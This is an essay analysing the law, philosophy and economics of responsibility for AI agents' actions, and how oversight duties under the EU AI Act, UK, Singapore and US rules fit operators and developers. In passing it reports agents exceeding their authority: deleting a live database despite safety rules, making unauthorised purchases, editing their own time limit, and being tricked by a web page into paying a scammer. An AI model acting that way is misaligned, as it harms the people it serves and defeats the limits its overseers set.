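Article 14 concerns the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

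- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These requirements cover all four components of effective oversight, so a provider can't comply just by adding a stop button to a system that nobody can follow. The measures must also be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. A more autonomous agent would therefore need stronger oversight, even though it is harder to watch.

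Under Article 26, the deployer, the business that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

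Suppose the retailer that employs Mia buys an AI system to rank job applicants and assigns her to oversee it. Under Article 26, the retailer would have to give her training, support and the authority to reject the system's rankings. The article doesn't mention time, but it would be hard to argue that a reviewer with 30 seconds per applicant has the necessary support. If the product gave her a score without enough information to interpret it, the provider might be in breach of Article 14. Mia has no duty under either article, so the Act places responsibility on the companies that decide what she can do.

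Article 14 is less convincing on automation bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. A provider could display a warning about over-reliance on every screen without changing anyone's behavior. The requirements on interpretation and monitoring are more promising because they may force the provider to change what people see.

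The Act can also place a heavy burden on a small operator. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. Suppose Ana gives a general-purpose agent 200 applications for a design job and asks it for a shortlist. Lawyers could disagree about whether this changes the agent's intended purpose. If it does, Ana would have to ensure that people can effectively oversee an agent whose code she can't alter. The original provider normally has to give the new one information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the product's terms might therefore release the provider from having to help Ana.

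The Act covers few of the tasks people commonly use agents for. Booking flights, ordering stock and answering ordinary emails are not high-risk uses, so neither article would have required Ana's agent to show her its message. The deployer's duties also do not apply to someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes.

The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

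Once these rules apply, national authorities will be able to fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a design firm with a turnover of €500,000 would face a fine of at most €15,000. A developer can't use its terms to exempt itself from Article 14, but the article doesn't cover who compensates an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected.

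### Singapore's framework and UK data protection law

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The regulator takes the limits of human supervision more seriously than most. The framework is voluntary, but organizations that deploy agents remain legally accountable for what the agents do.

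It says an organization should choose suitable tasks for the agent and restrict its tools, data and autonomy before it begins work. People should then approve actions at significant checkpoints, particularly before the agent does something irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. Both the PocketOS deletion and Ana's email would have been subject to this approval.

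The framework also warns that people come to trust an agent too much once it has performed reliably. It recommends that organizations keep approval requests short and informative, train reviewers to recognize common failures, and check from time to time whether human oversight still works. An organization that followed this advice would have noticed that Mia's quota left her no time to check most orders properly.

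Singapore's voluntary framework divides responsibility among model developers, companies that build agents, organizations that deploy them, and users. Under the framework, users need information about what an agent can do, and those who work with one also need training in how to supervise it. Better information would have helped Ana, but only a maker that follows the framework will provide it. The framework would also have little effect on a disclaimer unless the parties adopted its division of responsibility in their contract.

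According to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the regulators for data protection, communications and financial services jointly asked for views on agentic AI at the end of 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO holds that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The report is early thinking, not formal guidance, but the law it discusses is binding.

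That law gives the main duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A business that uses an agent to go through customer emails is normally a controller, whatever it is called in its contract with the developer. The developer can become a controller too, for instance if it uses the same emails to improve its own product. Agents make these roles harder to assign because they may collect data that neither company had thought about. The law doesn't apply to individuals who use an agent for purely personal or household purposes.

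UK data protection law also has a test for whether human supervision is genuine. The law treats a significant decision about a person, such as refusing them a loan, as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The organization must then provide extra safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and have a person intervene. The ICO has long advised that a reviewer who routinely accepts the system's recommendations doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against them.

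Under this test, the organization bears the consequences of weak supervision. A lender can't avoid the extra safeguards by having an employee approve 300 refusals in an hour, but under a typical responsibility disclaimer, those approvals would help the developer show that a person was in charge. The ICO's test doesn't cover Ana's meeting or Tom's flowers, because neither agent made a significant decision about anyone.

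### Financial firms and mistaken purchases

Financial regulators have generally applied their existing supervision rules to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 regulatory oversight report that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and reason through so many steps that firms could not easily trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms decide where a person needs to be involved, track what agents do, and restrict their behavior. The report creates no new duties, but firms must already supervise their business whatever technology they use.

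The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Under its existing rules, if a bank commits a breach, the authority can penalize the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who approved an agent without testing it could be penalized, while one who set sensible limits and acted on early warnings would have a defense that Ana's contract does not give her.

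US payment rules give much less protection to a person who delegates. Suppose Carol, a customer in Ohio, asks her agent to buy one coffee grinder for $90, and it buys ten for $900. If she uses a dot, OpenAI's terms direct her to her bank, but the bank may have no duty to refund her because it paid the amount the agent told it to.

Regulation E, which covers consumers' bank accounts and debit cards, protects Carol against unauthorized transfers. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone else started it without her authority and she got no benefit from it. Under the official interpretation, if a consumer lends her card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

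That interpretation was not written with software in mind, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. But Carol would probably lose however a bank classifies her agent. If the bank treats the agent as a tool, Carol made the purchase herself. If it treats the agent's developer as the buyer, Carol had given that company access to her account. She would have a better argument if the agent had found and used a card that she never connected.

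Credit cards give Carol a little more protection under Regulation Z, which limits liability for unauthorized use to $50. Here too, use counts as authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent that buys grinders with a card Carol supplied probably has at least one of these. But Regulation Z also lets a customer dispute a charge for goods that she or her "designated agent" did not accept, so Carol could refuse the delivery and dispute the charge on that ground. The bank might reply that her AI agent had accepted the goods for her, although the drafters meant a human representative.

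| What happens | What Carol owes on a debit card | What Carol owes on a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her card details to spend $900 | At most $50, if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft | At most $50 |
| Her agent buys ten grinders for $900 | Probably $900, unless the shop takes them back | Probably $900, though she could dispute the charge if she refuses delivery |
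| The shop takes $90 but never delivers | $90 under Regulation E, though the card network's own rules may help | Nothing, if she disputes the charge in time and the bank confirms the error |
| A web page tricks her agent into paying a scammer $900 | Unclear, because she gave the agent access but approved no such payment | Unclear, for the same reason |

In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections for purchases by agents "murky". That description fits the scam better than the ten grinders, for which the existing rules fairly clearly hold Carol responsible. A bank can still choose to refund her, and many shops would accept the return.

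Tom, the florist whose agent ordered $40,000 of flowers, has less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. The $50 limit can apply to business credit cards, but Tom gave his agent the card so it could order stock. The payment rules and the developer's terms would both put the loss on him.

Under both regulations, responsibility depends on whether someone had authority to pay, not on whether the customer could have watched the payment happen. Checking afterwards can help, because Carol generally has 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error, but in this case neither the bank nor the shop made one.

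### Where the regulators differ

Regulators mostly agree that a business can't avoid responsibility for its AI agent's actions by blaming the agent. They disagree more about how much that responsibility depends on the ability to supervise the agent, and about what responsibilities consumers and developers have.

| Statement or rule | Force in December 2026 | Who is responsible | Does responsibility depend on the ability to supervise? |
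|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance | Guidance on binding law | Businesses that use agents to deal with consumers | No, but businesses are expected to supervise |
| Ferguson's remarks | Speech | Whoever directs the agent | Not in the hammer comparison, though the FTC's unfairness test considers what consumers could avoid |
| Super Intelligence Force warning | Official warning | Developers | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law that doesn't apply yet | Developers and deployers, each for separate duties | The duties are meant to make supervision possible |
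| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Organizations that deploy agents, with roles for developers and users | Organizations are expected to check that supervision works |
| UK data protection law | Binding law | Organizations that decide how to use personal data | Extra duties apply if human involvement isn't meaningful |
| US payment rules | Binding law | Usually the customer who gave the agent access | No |

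These positions can all apply to one product because they deal with different relationships. If a British shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the CMA can fine the shop even if the developer caused the fault, and the customer doesn't need to know which company trained the model. The shop and the developer must still divide the cost between them. Apart from the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, the rules do little to stop the developer from assigning most of it to the shop.

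The largest disagreement concerns individual consumers. The CMA worries that they will lose the ability to supervise their agents, and the AI Act gives consumers no oversight duties. Yet OpenAI's terms require users of dots to supervise them, and US payment rules will usually make Carol pay for ten coffee grinders whether or not she could have supervised her agent.

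## Is it fair or useful to hold operators responsible for what they cannot supervise?

Carol could not have watched her agent buy ten coffee grinders, but she chose to use an agent, set its task and gave it a card. If it had found her one grinder at a good price, she would have kept the saving. The shop has her name on the order and may not know who developed the agent. Employers are in much the same position. A florist whose delivery driver hits a parked car usually has to pay for the damage, even though the florist was in the shop at the time.

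None of these points depends on Carol being able to supervise each purchase. If they are sound, a disclaimer could be fair even when effective oversight is impossible.

### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

Philosophers call it "tracing" when a person is blamed for something they couldn't control because of an earlier choice that they could. The person must also have been able to foresee what might follow from that choice. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian while driving home. By then his reflexes are too slow for him to avoid her, but he is still to blame because he controlled whether to get drunk and should have known the risk.

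Ana could choose whether to connect her email account to the booking agent. If she could also have foreseen the result, having no chance to stop the message to her client doesn't excuse her.

Philosophers dispute how much she needed to foresee. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail the knowledge requirement. In one example, Jeff deliberately turns himself into a jerk at 15 to attract girls. In middle age he cruelly lays off a group of employees, which no 15-year-old could have predicted. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, rethink the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff needed to foresee only that a jerk would treat people badly, not the layoffs themselves.

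Their reply makes it easier to blame operators, who can rarely predict a particular error but may know what kinds of errors agents make. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that after the published incidents, a business that deploys an agent knows or ought to know that it may exceed its instructions and do something irreversible. A company that now gives an agent access to its only copy of a database can't claim that its deletion was unforeseeable.

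But a description can be so general that it covers everything. Ana surely knew that "the agent might do something I don't want", but knowing this gave her no reason to choose one precaution over another. Tracing is more convincing when the operator could foresee a risk specific enough to act on. Ana could have guessed that an agent with access to her email might send a bad message. The obvious precaution was a drafts-only setting, but her product didn't have one, so the only choice left to criticize is her decision to use the product at all.

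*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defends that sort of criticism. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver can't control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to users of self-driving cars. Nobody can predict when or where such a car will hit a cyclist, but users know, or ought to know, that it could.

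The comparison leaves out that the driver probably knows more about his seizures than the carmaker does, whereas an operator usually knows far less than the developer about how an agent fails.

A developer's assurances can also reduce what an operator should be expected to foresee. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. But OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as paying. Given that safeguard, logging in looks quite reasonable, though it would look careless if the agent were allowed to buy things without asking.

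### The responsibility gap

The handbook chapter accepts that nobody may be responsible when a harm was unforeseeable. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thought that learning machines would make such cases common. With an ordinary machine, he argued, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither party can predict its behavior.

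Matthias imagined an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody else chose those settings either. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for a machine they couldn't sufficiently control, and he called the resulting lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

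He didn't think supervision could close the gap, because a machine may work too fast for a person to follow or have information the person lacks. One of his examples was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could in principle verify every diagnosis, but if experts were available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Ana's agent raises the same difficulty.

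His argument applies better to the operators of today's agents than to their developers. It relies on machines that change while in use, but the model inside a deployed agent generally stays the same until the developer updates it. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, though not in every situation they will encounter. The operator has no equivalent of the old manual, because no document can list what an agent will do.

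Matthias's conclusion also depends heavily on his assumption that society can't do without these machines. If operators have no real alternative, it is harsh to blame them for choosing a machine they can't control. The assumption is plausible for the system that regulates a nuclear power plant, another of his examples, but less plausible for Ana, who could have booked her own flight.

### How much people use agents

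The option of not using an agent is also central to the economic case for operator responsibility. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who is liable only for negligence can avoid liability by driving carefully. Careful driving still causes some accidents, but since the driver won't pay for them, he has no financial reason to make fewer trips. Under strict liability he pays for accidents even when he drives carefully, so he will skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

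Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm to an outsider each time a business deploys it on a certain job. The expected harm is $1,000. The business can have someone review the agent's work for $500, which cuts the chance to 0.9% and the expected harm to $900. The review would cost $500 and prevent only $100 of expected harm, so a court that compared the two figures would not call the business careless for skipping it.

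If the business is liable only for negligence, it will therefore deploy the agent even for a job worth just $300 to it, and outsiders will bear $1,000 of expected harm. If it is strictly liable, it will turn the job down, and society will be $700 better off. So operator liability can be useful even when supervision is nearly worthless, because it discourages deployments that aren't worth their risk.

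This depends on the operator being able to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay and the chance of never being sued among the factors that determine how well liability works. A firm with only $20,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $200 (1% × $20,000) and it will still take the $300 job. Operator liability is therefore likely to restrain a large retailer more than a small design firm or a private person.

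The operator also has to know the risk. Someone who believes the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 will expect to lose $10 and take the job regardless of the law.

Making the developer pay can produce the same restraint. Shavell points out that if taxi drivers are strictly liable for hitting pedestrians, they will raise their fares and people will take fewer taxis. A developer that had to pay for its agents' accidents would likewise charge more, and customers would stop using agents for jobs that weren't worth the higher price.

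### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

If either party's liability can discourage excessive use, it makes sense to ask which of them can do more to make each deployment safe. Guido Calabresi made this kind of question central to the law of accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, he thought that the law should do justice and, beyond that, minimize the total cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration. One way to minimize that total is to place each loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

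Now suppose the developer in the example could add a safeguard for $50 per deployment. It would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.2% and the expected harm from $1,000 to $200, a saving of $800. A review by the operator still costs $500 and removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Operator's review | $500 | $900 | $1,400 |
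| Developer's safeguard | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| Both | $550 | $180 | $730 |

In this example, the best result comes from using the safeguard without human review, because the review costs more than the harm it prevents.

**If the operator pays for all the harm**, she won't review, because reviewing would cost her $500 and save her only $100. The developer won't add the safeguard unless its customers pay for it, because the $800 saving would go to the operator. The total cost stays at $1,000, so the operator will turn down a job worth $600, even though with the safeguard it would have been worth $350 more than it cost.

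**If the developer pays for all the harm**, it will spend $50 to save $800 and expect to pay out the remaining $200, so it will have to charge about $250 more per deployment. Operators will then use the agent whenever a job is worth more than that to them. But this works only if operators pay by the job. On a flat monthly subscription, another deployment costs them nothing, so they will run the agent for jobs that aren't worth the risk.

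The operator may also neglect cheap precautions of her own. Suppose she could spend $20 to restrict the agent to the files it needs, which would halve the remaining risk. With the developer's safeguard already in place, this would reduce expected losses by another $100. But if the developer pays for all losses, the operator has no financial reason to spend the $20.

**If they each pay half**, both have a reason to act. The operator saves at least $50 by spending $20 on the restriction, and the developer saves at least $200 by spending $50 on the safeguard. The operator still won't pay for a review. With both measures, the total cost falls to $170, the lowest in the example.

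Even without the operator's restriction, the safeguard is worth $50 to a developer that bears only 6.25% of the harm ($50 ÷ $800). Contract terms can easily push the developer's share below that. If the $100,000 loss fell on the operator and her contract capped the developer's liability at $240, as Tom's does, the developer would bear at most 0.24% of the loss, and the safeguard would save it less than $2. If the loss fell on an outsider who successfully sued the developer, an indemnity could require the operator to reimburse the whole cost.

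American rules on shared fault can have a similar effect when operators sue over their own losses. Haykel counts five jurisdictions in which a person who is even 1% at fault for their own injury recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once that person's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, and only 12 simply reduce the award in proportion to fault. An operator who was two-thirds at fault would recover a third of the loss in those 12 states and nothing almost everywhere else. Sharing responsibility gives developers little reason to add safeguards if they so often owe nothing.

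The conclusion depends on the example's invented figures. Haykel argues that developers will often be the cheapest cost avoiders for agents, because they control the design, training data and safety measures, while users generally lack both expertise and control. Anthropic's test supports this argument for dangerous commands, because its monitor caught far more of them than people did. But PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere fairly cheaply, and Cursor's developers could not have done that for it.

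The cheapest cost avoider therefore varies with the type of harm. A disclaimer that places every loss on the operator will assign many losses to the wrong party, and so would a law that placed every loss on the developer. Deciding each case separately would be more accurate, but it would require lawyers and experts, whose fees are among the costs Calabresi wanted to reduce.

### Can customers bargain for a better arrangement?

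A developer could object that a disclaimer needn't stop anyone from adding the safeguard. An operator who bears the whole loss should be willing to pay an extra $100 for a safeguard that saves her $800, and the developer would spend $50 of that on adding it and keep the rest. On this view, the safeguard gets built regardless of the contract, which only determines who pays whom.

Shavell shows that that reasoning is right if customers know exactly how risky each seller's product is. They will then compare the full price, meaning the market price plus the losses they expect to bear. Expected harm adds $1,000 to the full price of the unsafe agent, while expected harm and the safeguard together add $250 to that of the safer one. Informed customers will buy the safer agent, and competition will force other developers to copy it, whether the law makes the developer or the customer liable.

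The reasoning fails if customers know only how risky agents are on average. Shavell's example is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene has to charge more for meals that look the same, and it loses customers to cheaper places. Shavell concluded that courts should not then let the restaurant argue that its diners had accepted the risk, even though they knew the average risk.

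Buyers of AI agents seem unable to tell which ones are safer, because few developers publish the results of safety tests. This is a strong argument against terms that place the use of an agent "solely at your own risk". Knowing that agents in general make mistakes doesn't allow customers to reward the developer whose agent makes fewer. Customers may not even know the average error rate, and those who believe an advertisement that says they are always in control will probably underestimate it.

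Shavell's analysis leaves out guarantees that a seller might offer, though he notes that customers who realize how little they know might insist on one. A large retailer might get a guarantee from a developer. Ana has to accept the standard terms or go without, and her client has no say in the terms.

The lack of guarantees has at least two possible explanations. A defender of disclaimers could say that guarantees cost more than they are worth to customers, since otherwise some developer would sell them. That may be true of an unlimited guarantee for a $20 subscription. But demand would also be weak if customers underestimated the risk, because they wouldn't pay for protection against it.

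### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Perhaps the simplest argument for making businesses responsible for their AI agents is that they already answer for their human staff. Schneier and the UK's consumer regulator both make this comparison. A business's responsibility for its staff doesn't depend on whether it was watching them, and employers have never been able to watch all their staff.

The comparison works well when an outsider has a claim against a business. The business selects the agent, decides where to use it and profits from it. It can also spread the cost of accidents. A shop that takes 20,000 orders a year could recover a $40,000 loss by adding $2 to each one.

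It works less well as a description of how much control the business has. A manager can leave an employee unsupervised because the employee already understands much of the job. Baum and colleagues point out that staff absorb an organization's expectations through training and experience, and that a manager can discover a misunderstanding by talking to them. Neither process is reliable with an AI agent. A human assistant in Ana's office would probably have known without being told that you don't move a client's meeting to save €50.

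Employers also check references and discipline people who make mistakes. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that such methods transfer poorly to agents because they assume a continuous person who develops through experience. An agent's good record is evidence that it will perform well under familiar conditions, but not that it has the good character that lets an employer trust an experienced employee with an unfamiliar problem.

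The law can also act on a human employee directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that employees can be liable for their own wrongs alongside their employers, which gives them a reason to be careful when nobody is looking. The paper argues that the law will eventually need a way to hold AI agents themselves accountable too. For now, a court can't fine an agent or award damages against it. This strengthens the case for letting victims claim from the business, and for involving the developer, which has more influence than anyone else over how the agent behaves unsupervised.

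The comparison is much less useful to developers in their own disputes with operators. An employer's liability protects the person the employee injured, but it doesn't establish that whoever trained and supplied the employee owes the employer nothing. If a staffing agency sent Tom a buyer it knew sometimes placed wild orders, he would still have to pay his wholesaler, but he would have good reason to complain to the agency.

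The comparison with employers is weaker still for consumers. Carol runs no business, has no customers to share the cost with and can't hire someone to check on her agent. She is more like a customer of a cleaning company. The customer gives the cleaner a key and a list of tasks, but the company chose and trained the cleaner, and most people would expect the company to pay if the cleaner broke a window. Giving the cleaner a key and instructions doesn't make the customer an employer, so a developer couldn't show that Carol is like an employer just by pointing out that she gives her agent instructions and decides when it works.

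Schneier seems less certain about consumers. He discusses Visa's partnership with OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the customer doesn't want. If it won't, he sees no reason anyone would trust the system.

Ana falls between Carol and a large company. She uses her agent for profit and can raise her fees, so it seems reasonable for her to answer to her client for the agent's mistakes. But she has about as much influence over its design as Carol has over her own agent's.

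### Blame and compensation

Some of these arguments are about who deserves blame and others are about who should pay, and the answers can differ. Tracing is about blame, so even if it shows that Ana was a little careless to connect her email, it doesn't follow that she should bear the whole loss when the maker could have prevented it by adding a setting.

Calabresi's principle is about who should pay and doesn't identify a wrongdoer, and strict liability doesn't need one either. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes a neighboring house. If moving is the cheapest solution, Calabresi's principle may require the household to move even though it did nothing wrong.

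Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look stronger than it is. It may well be unjust to condemn people for a machine they couldn't control, but requiring them to pay for the damage may still be fair, particularly if they profited from the machine and could insure against the loss. He accepts that society can spread the cost of a blameless accident through taxation and insurance. If so, victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

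The handbook chapter goes further and argues that a responsibility gap might not matter much, because a programmer can often stop an error from happening again without anyone being punished. That is true if the programmer's employer wants the error fixed. But in the numerical example, the developer has no financial reason to fix anything when operators bear all the losses, so even if blame is unnecessary, some liability is probably still needed.

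Baum and colleagues separate blame from the duty to explain. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. An operator who took reasonable precautions still owes an explanation, but she may be able to justify what she did, or excuse it by showing that she couldn't reasonably have known better. She is open to blame if she was careless. The provider also has to answer if she did her part and the product failed to follow reasonable instructions.

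They also insist that responsibility isn't "a pie" in which a larger slice for one party means a smaller slice for the other. Ana and the maker can each owe her client a full explanation. People don't seem to judge this way. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user lower ratings when the story included a developer, while their judgments of the AI barely changed. The operator may therefore get more of the blame when the developer stays out of sight.

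Compensation, unlike explanation, is a fixed total to be divided, because the client should get the photographer's fee only once. One defensible arrangement would have Ana pay the client promptly, since the client knows her, and then recover most of the money from the maker, which could have prevented the mistake more cheaply. Under the maker's terms, she can pay the client but probably can't recover that share from the maker.

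## What would bring responsibility and oversight closer together?

Ana pays for the idle photographer because her contract makes her responsible for an email that she had no way to stop. One way to correct this is to give her real control over the agent. Another is to move more of the cost to the maker, which already has that control. The second could lead to the first, because a maker that has to pay for unwanted emails has a reason to build a drafts-only setting.

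### Limits that don't depend on watching

Passi and Singh divide steering, the work an operator does before a run, into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open or how many tool calls it can make, and can make particular errors impossible. Guidance is advice about how to work within those boundaries, and it only makes errors less likely. PocketOS's written safety rules were guidance, and the agent deleted the live database anyway. It could not have done so with a token that lacked permission to delete storage.

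Narrow permissions make an agent somewhat less useful. If Ana's agent can read her email but not send any, it can find out when her meeting starts, but she has to tell the hotel herself that she will arrive late. Narrow permissions also take time to set up, and people in a hurry will choose whatever works first time. They would be the easy option if makers started every agent with few permissions and let it request others for a single job, though each request would give Ana another prompt to read.

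A weekly spending limit would suit Tom, who usually orders $800 of flowers a week. A limit of $1,600 would have cut his worst possible loss from $40,000 to $1,600. A limit on each order wouldn't be enough, because the agent could place 25 orders of $1,600. Tom would have to remember to raise the weekly limit before Valentine's Day, or he would run out of roses in his best week. His card provider should enforce the limit, since an agent may try to get around a limit it can edit, as Sakana's AI Scientist did with its time limit. Spending limits also don't prevent errors that involve no spending, such as sending a mistaken email.

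Reversible actions help with mistakes that nobody predicted, but they can cost more than they save. Suppose a refundable ticket costs Ana €60 extra, a wrong booking wastes €360, and the agent books wrongly once in 50 trips. Being able to cancel saves her an average of €7.20 a trip, so the refundable ticket is worth the extra €60 only if the agent gets at least one booking in six wrong. Delaying file deletion by 48 hours is much better value because it costs little more than the storage. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes also costs little, but it only helps if Ana checks them in that time.

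### Prompts and records that people can use

Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often as they saw more prompts, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands. Both findings suggest that asking people fewer, larger questions would help. Neither comes from a test of less frequent prompts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

An agent that asks for approval only before it sends a message, spends money or shares a file would save its operator time. If Ana's agent takes 200 actions a week and she spends 20 seconds reviewing each, she loses more than an hour. Under this rule she might get six prompts and could spend a full minute on each. The rule would have caught the email to her client but not the change to her own calendar, which she could have reversed. The agent also has to wait for an answer, so a cheap fare may disappear while Ana is in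 a meeting.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Ana's agent shared her projects folder with a new client, four reasonable-looking steps led to a result she would have refused. A single prompt saying that the client could open 31 invoices belonging to other customers would probably have stopped her.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. Ana could click on the new meeting time and find the fare search and the email that led to it. The feature should use the record of what the agent did, not an explanation that the model writes afterwards. Passi and Singh also want builders to provide understandable settings, with guidance on what each one changes.

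Passi and Singh's third recommendation for builders is selective transparency. An expert doing risky work may need to see every tool call, while a novice may be better off with alerts and a short summary. This would avoid 7,230-word logs, but somebody has to choose what to leave out, and the short summary "Updating calendar" left out the fact Ana needed. Passi and Singh draw mainly on fieldwork and don't report how many more errors people catch with these features. The best support is indirect and comes from the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in which programmers who looked at exact changes to files were less likely to approve several kinds of action carelessly.

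More detailed prompts are an expensive substitute for better design. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers gave an agent either a sparse prompt or a detailed one with intermediate steps and helper functions. The agent did only "a little worse" with the sparse prompt, and the detailed one cost more to run. This was one small experiment, but it gives little reason to just tell operators to write longer instructions.

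### What deployers would have to change

An organization that deploys agents also has a role in making supervision possible. Passi and Singh recommend that it secure audit rights before adopting an agent, including access to incident logs, independent assessment and fixed data retention periods. It should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases where the answer looks right but the method was wrong. It should also name the people who can halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and treat this as part of their jobs.

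Their final recommendation is oversight at several levels. Individual users need controls, teams need a way to review work and pass problems upwards, and the organization needs audits. This helps because an employee who sees one odd order may not know that colleagues have seen twenty like it.

For the flower retailer, the cost is mostly wages. Mia needs two minutes to check an order properly, so checking all 900 each day would take 30 hours, or four employees. The retailer could instead have software pick out the 100 largest or strangest orders and add 50 at random. Mia could check those 150 in five hours. The $40,000 order would almost certainly be among them. The random sample is meant to catch small errors repeated across hundreds of ordinary orders, though these might take longer to find.

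Ana can use very little of this advice. She can decide to check her agent's work on Fridays, but no maker will negotiate audit rights with a customer who pays €20 a month.

### Contracts in which the developer accepts some risk

Loyal Agents proposes that the companies that provide agents accept defined duties to their customers. These duties are limited, so the company doesn't promise that the agent will never make a mistake. The maker of Ana's agent could promise that it won't email anyone outside her firm without her approval. The maker can enforce that promise in software, and Ana can easily prove it if the maker breaks the promise.

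A maker that builds on another company's model may have to carry this risk alone, because the large developers haven't accepted such duties. A low liability cap would also weaken the maker's promise. If the maker owes Ana a duty to ask first but caps its liability at a year's fees, it would pay at most €240 for breaking that duty. The contract would need a separate, higher limit for broken promises, perhaps €5,000, and a term that stops the maker from using an indemnity to recover the money from her.

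Developer indemnities are a stronger version of the same idea. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), standard indemnities may cover intellectual-property claims but don't usually cover an agent's actions, such as sending a supplier the wrong order or rejecting a job applicant unfairly. A developer could extend them to these actions if the operator kept the safeguards on and stayed within the recommended permissions. The developer would then pay for failures that happened despite those precautions, leaving the operator to pay for the results of their own choices.

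Clifford Chance also finds that customers often lack contractual rights to see logs, to override or suspend an agent, or to get the supplier's help in an investigation. It thinks customers may be able to negotiate those rights for high-value or bespoke systems, along with higher liability caps and broader indemnities. It warns that this may not be possible for off-the-shelf tools, but it expects suppliers to offer more as the market matures, as they did with online business software. Until then, it advises customers with weak contracts to keep agents away from high-stakes decisions, which is the first route.

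### Insurance

Insurance could make it affordable for a developer to promise to cover customers' losses. Suppose one customer in 10,000 loses $40,000 each year. The average cost is $4 a year per customer, or about 33 cents a month on a $20 plan, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

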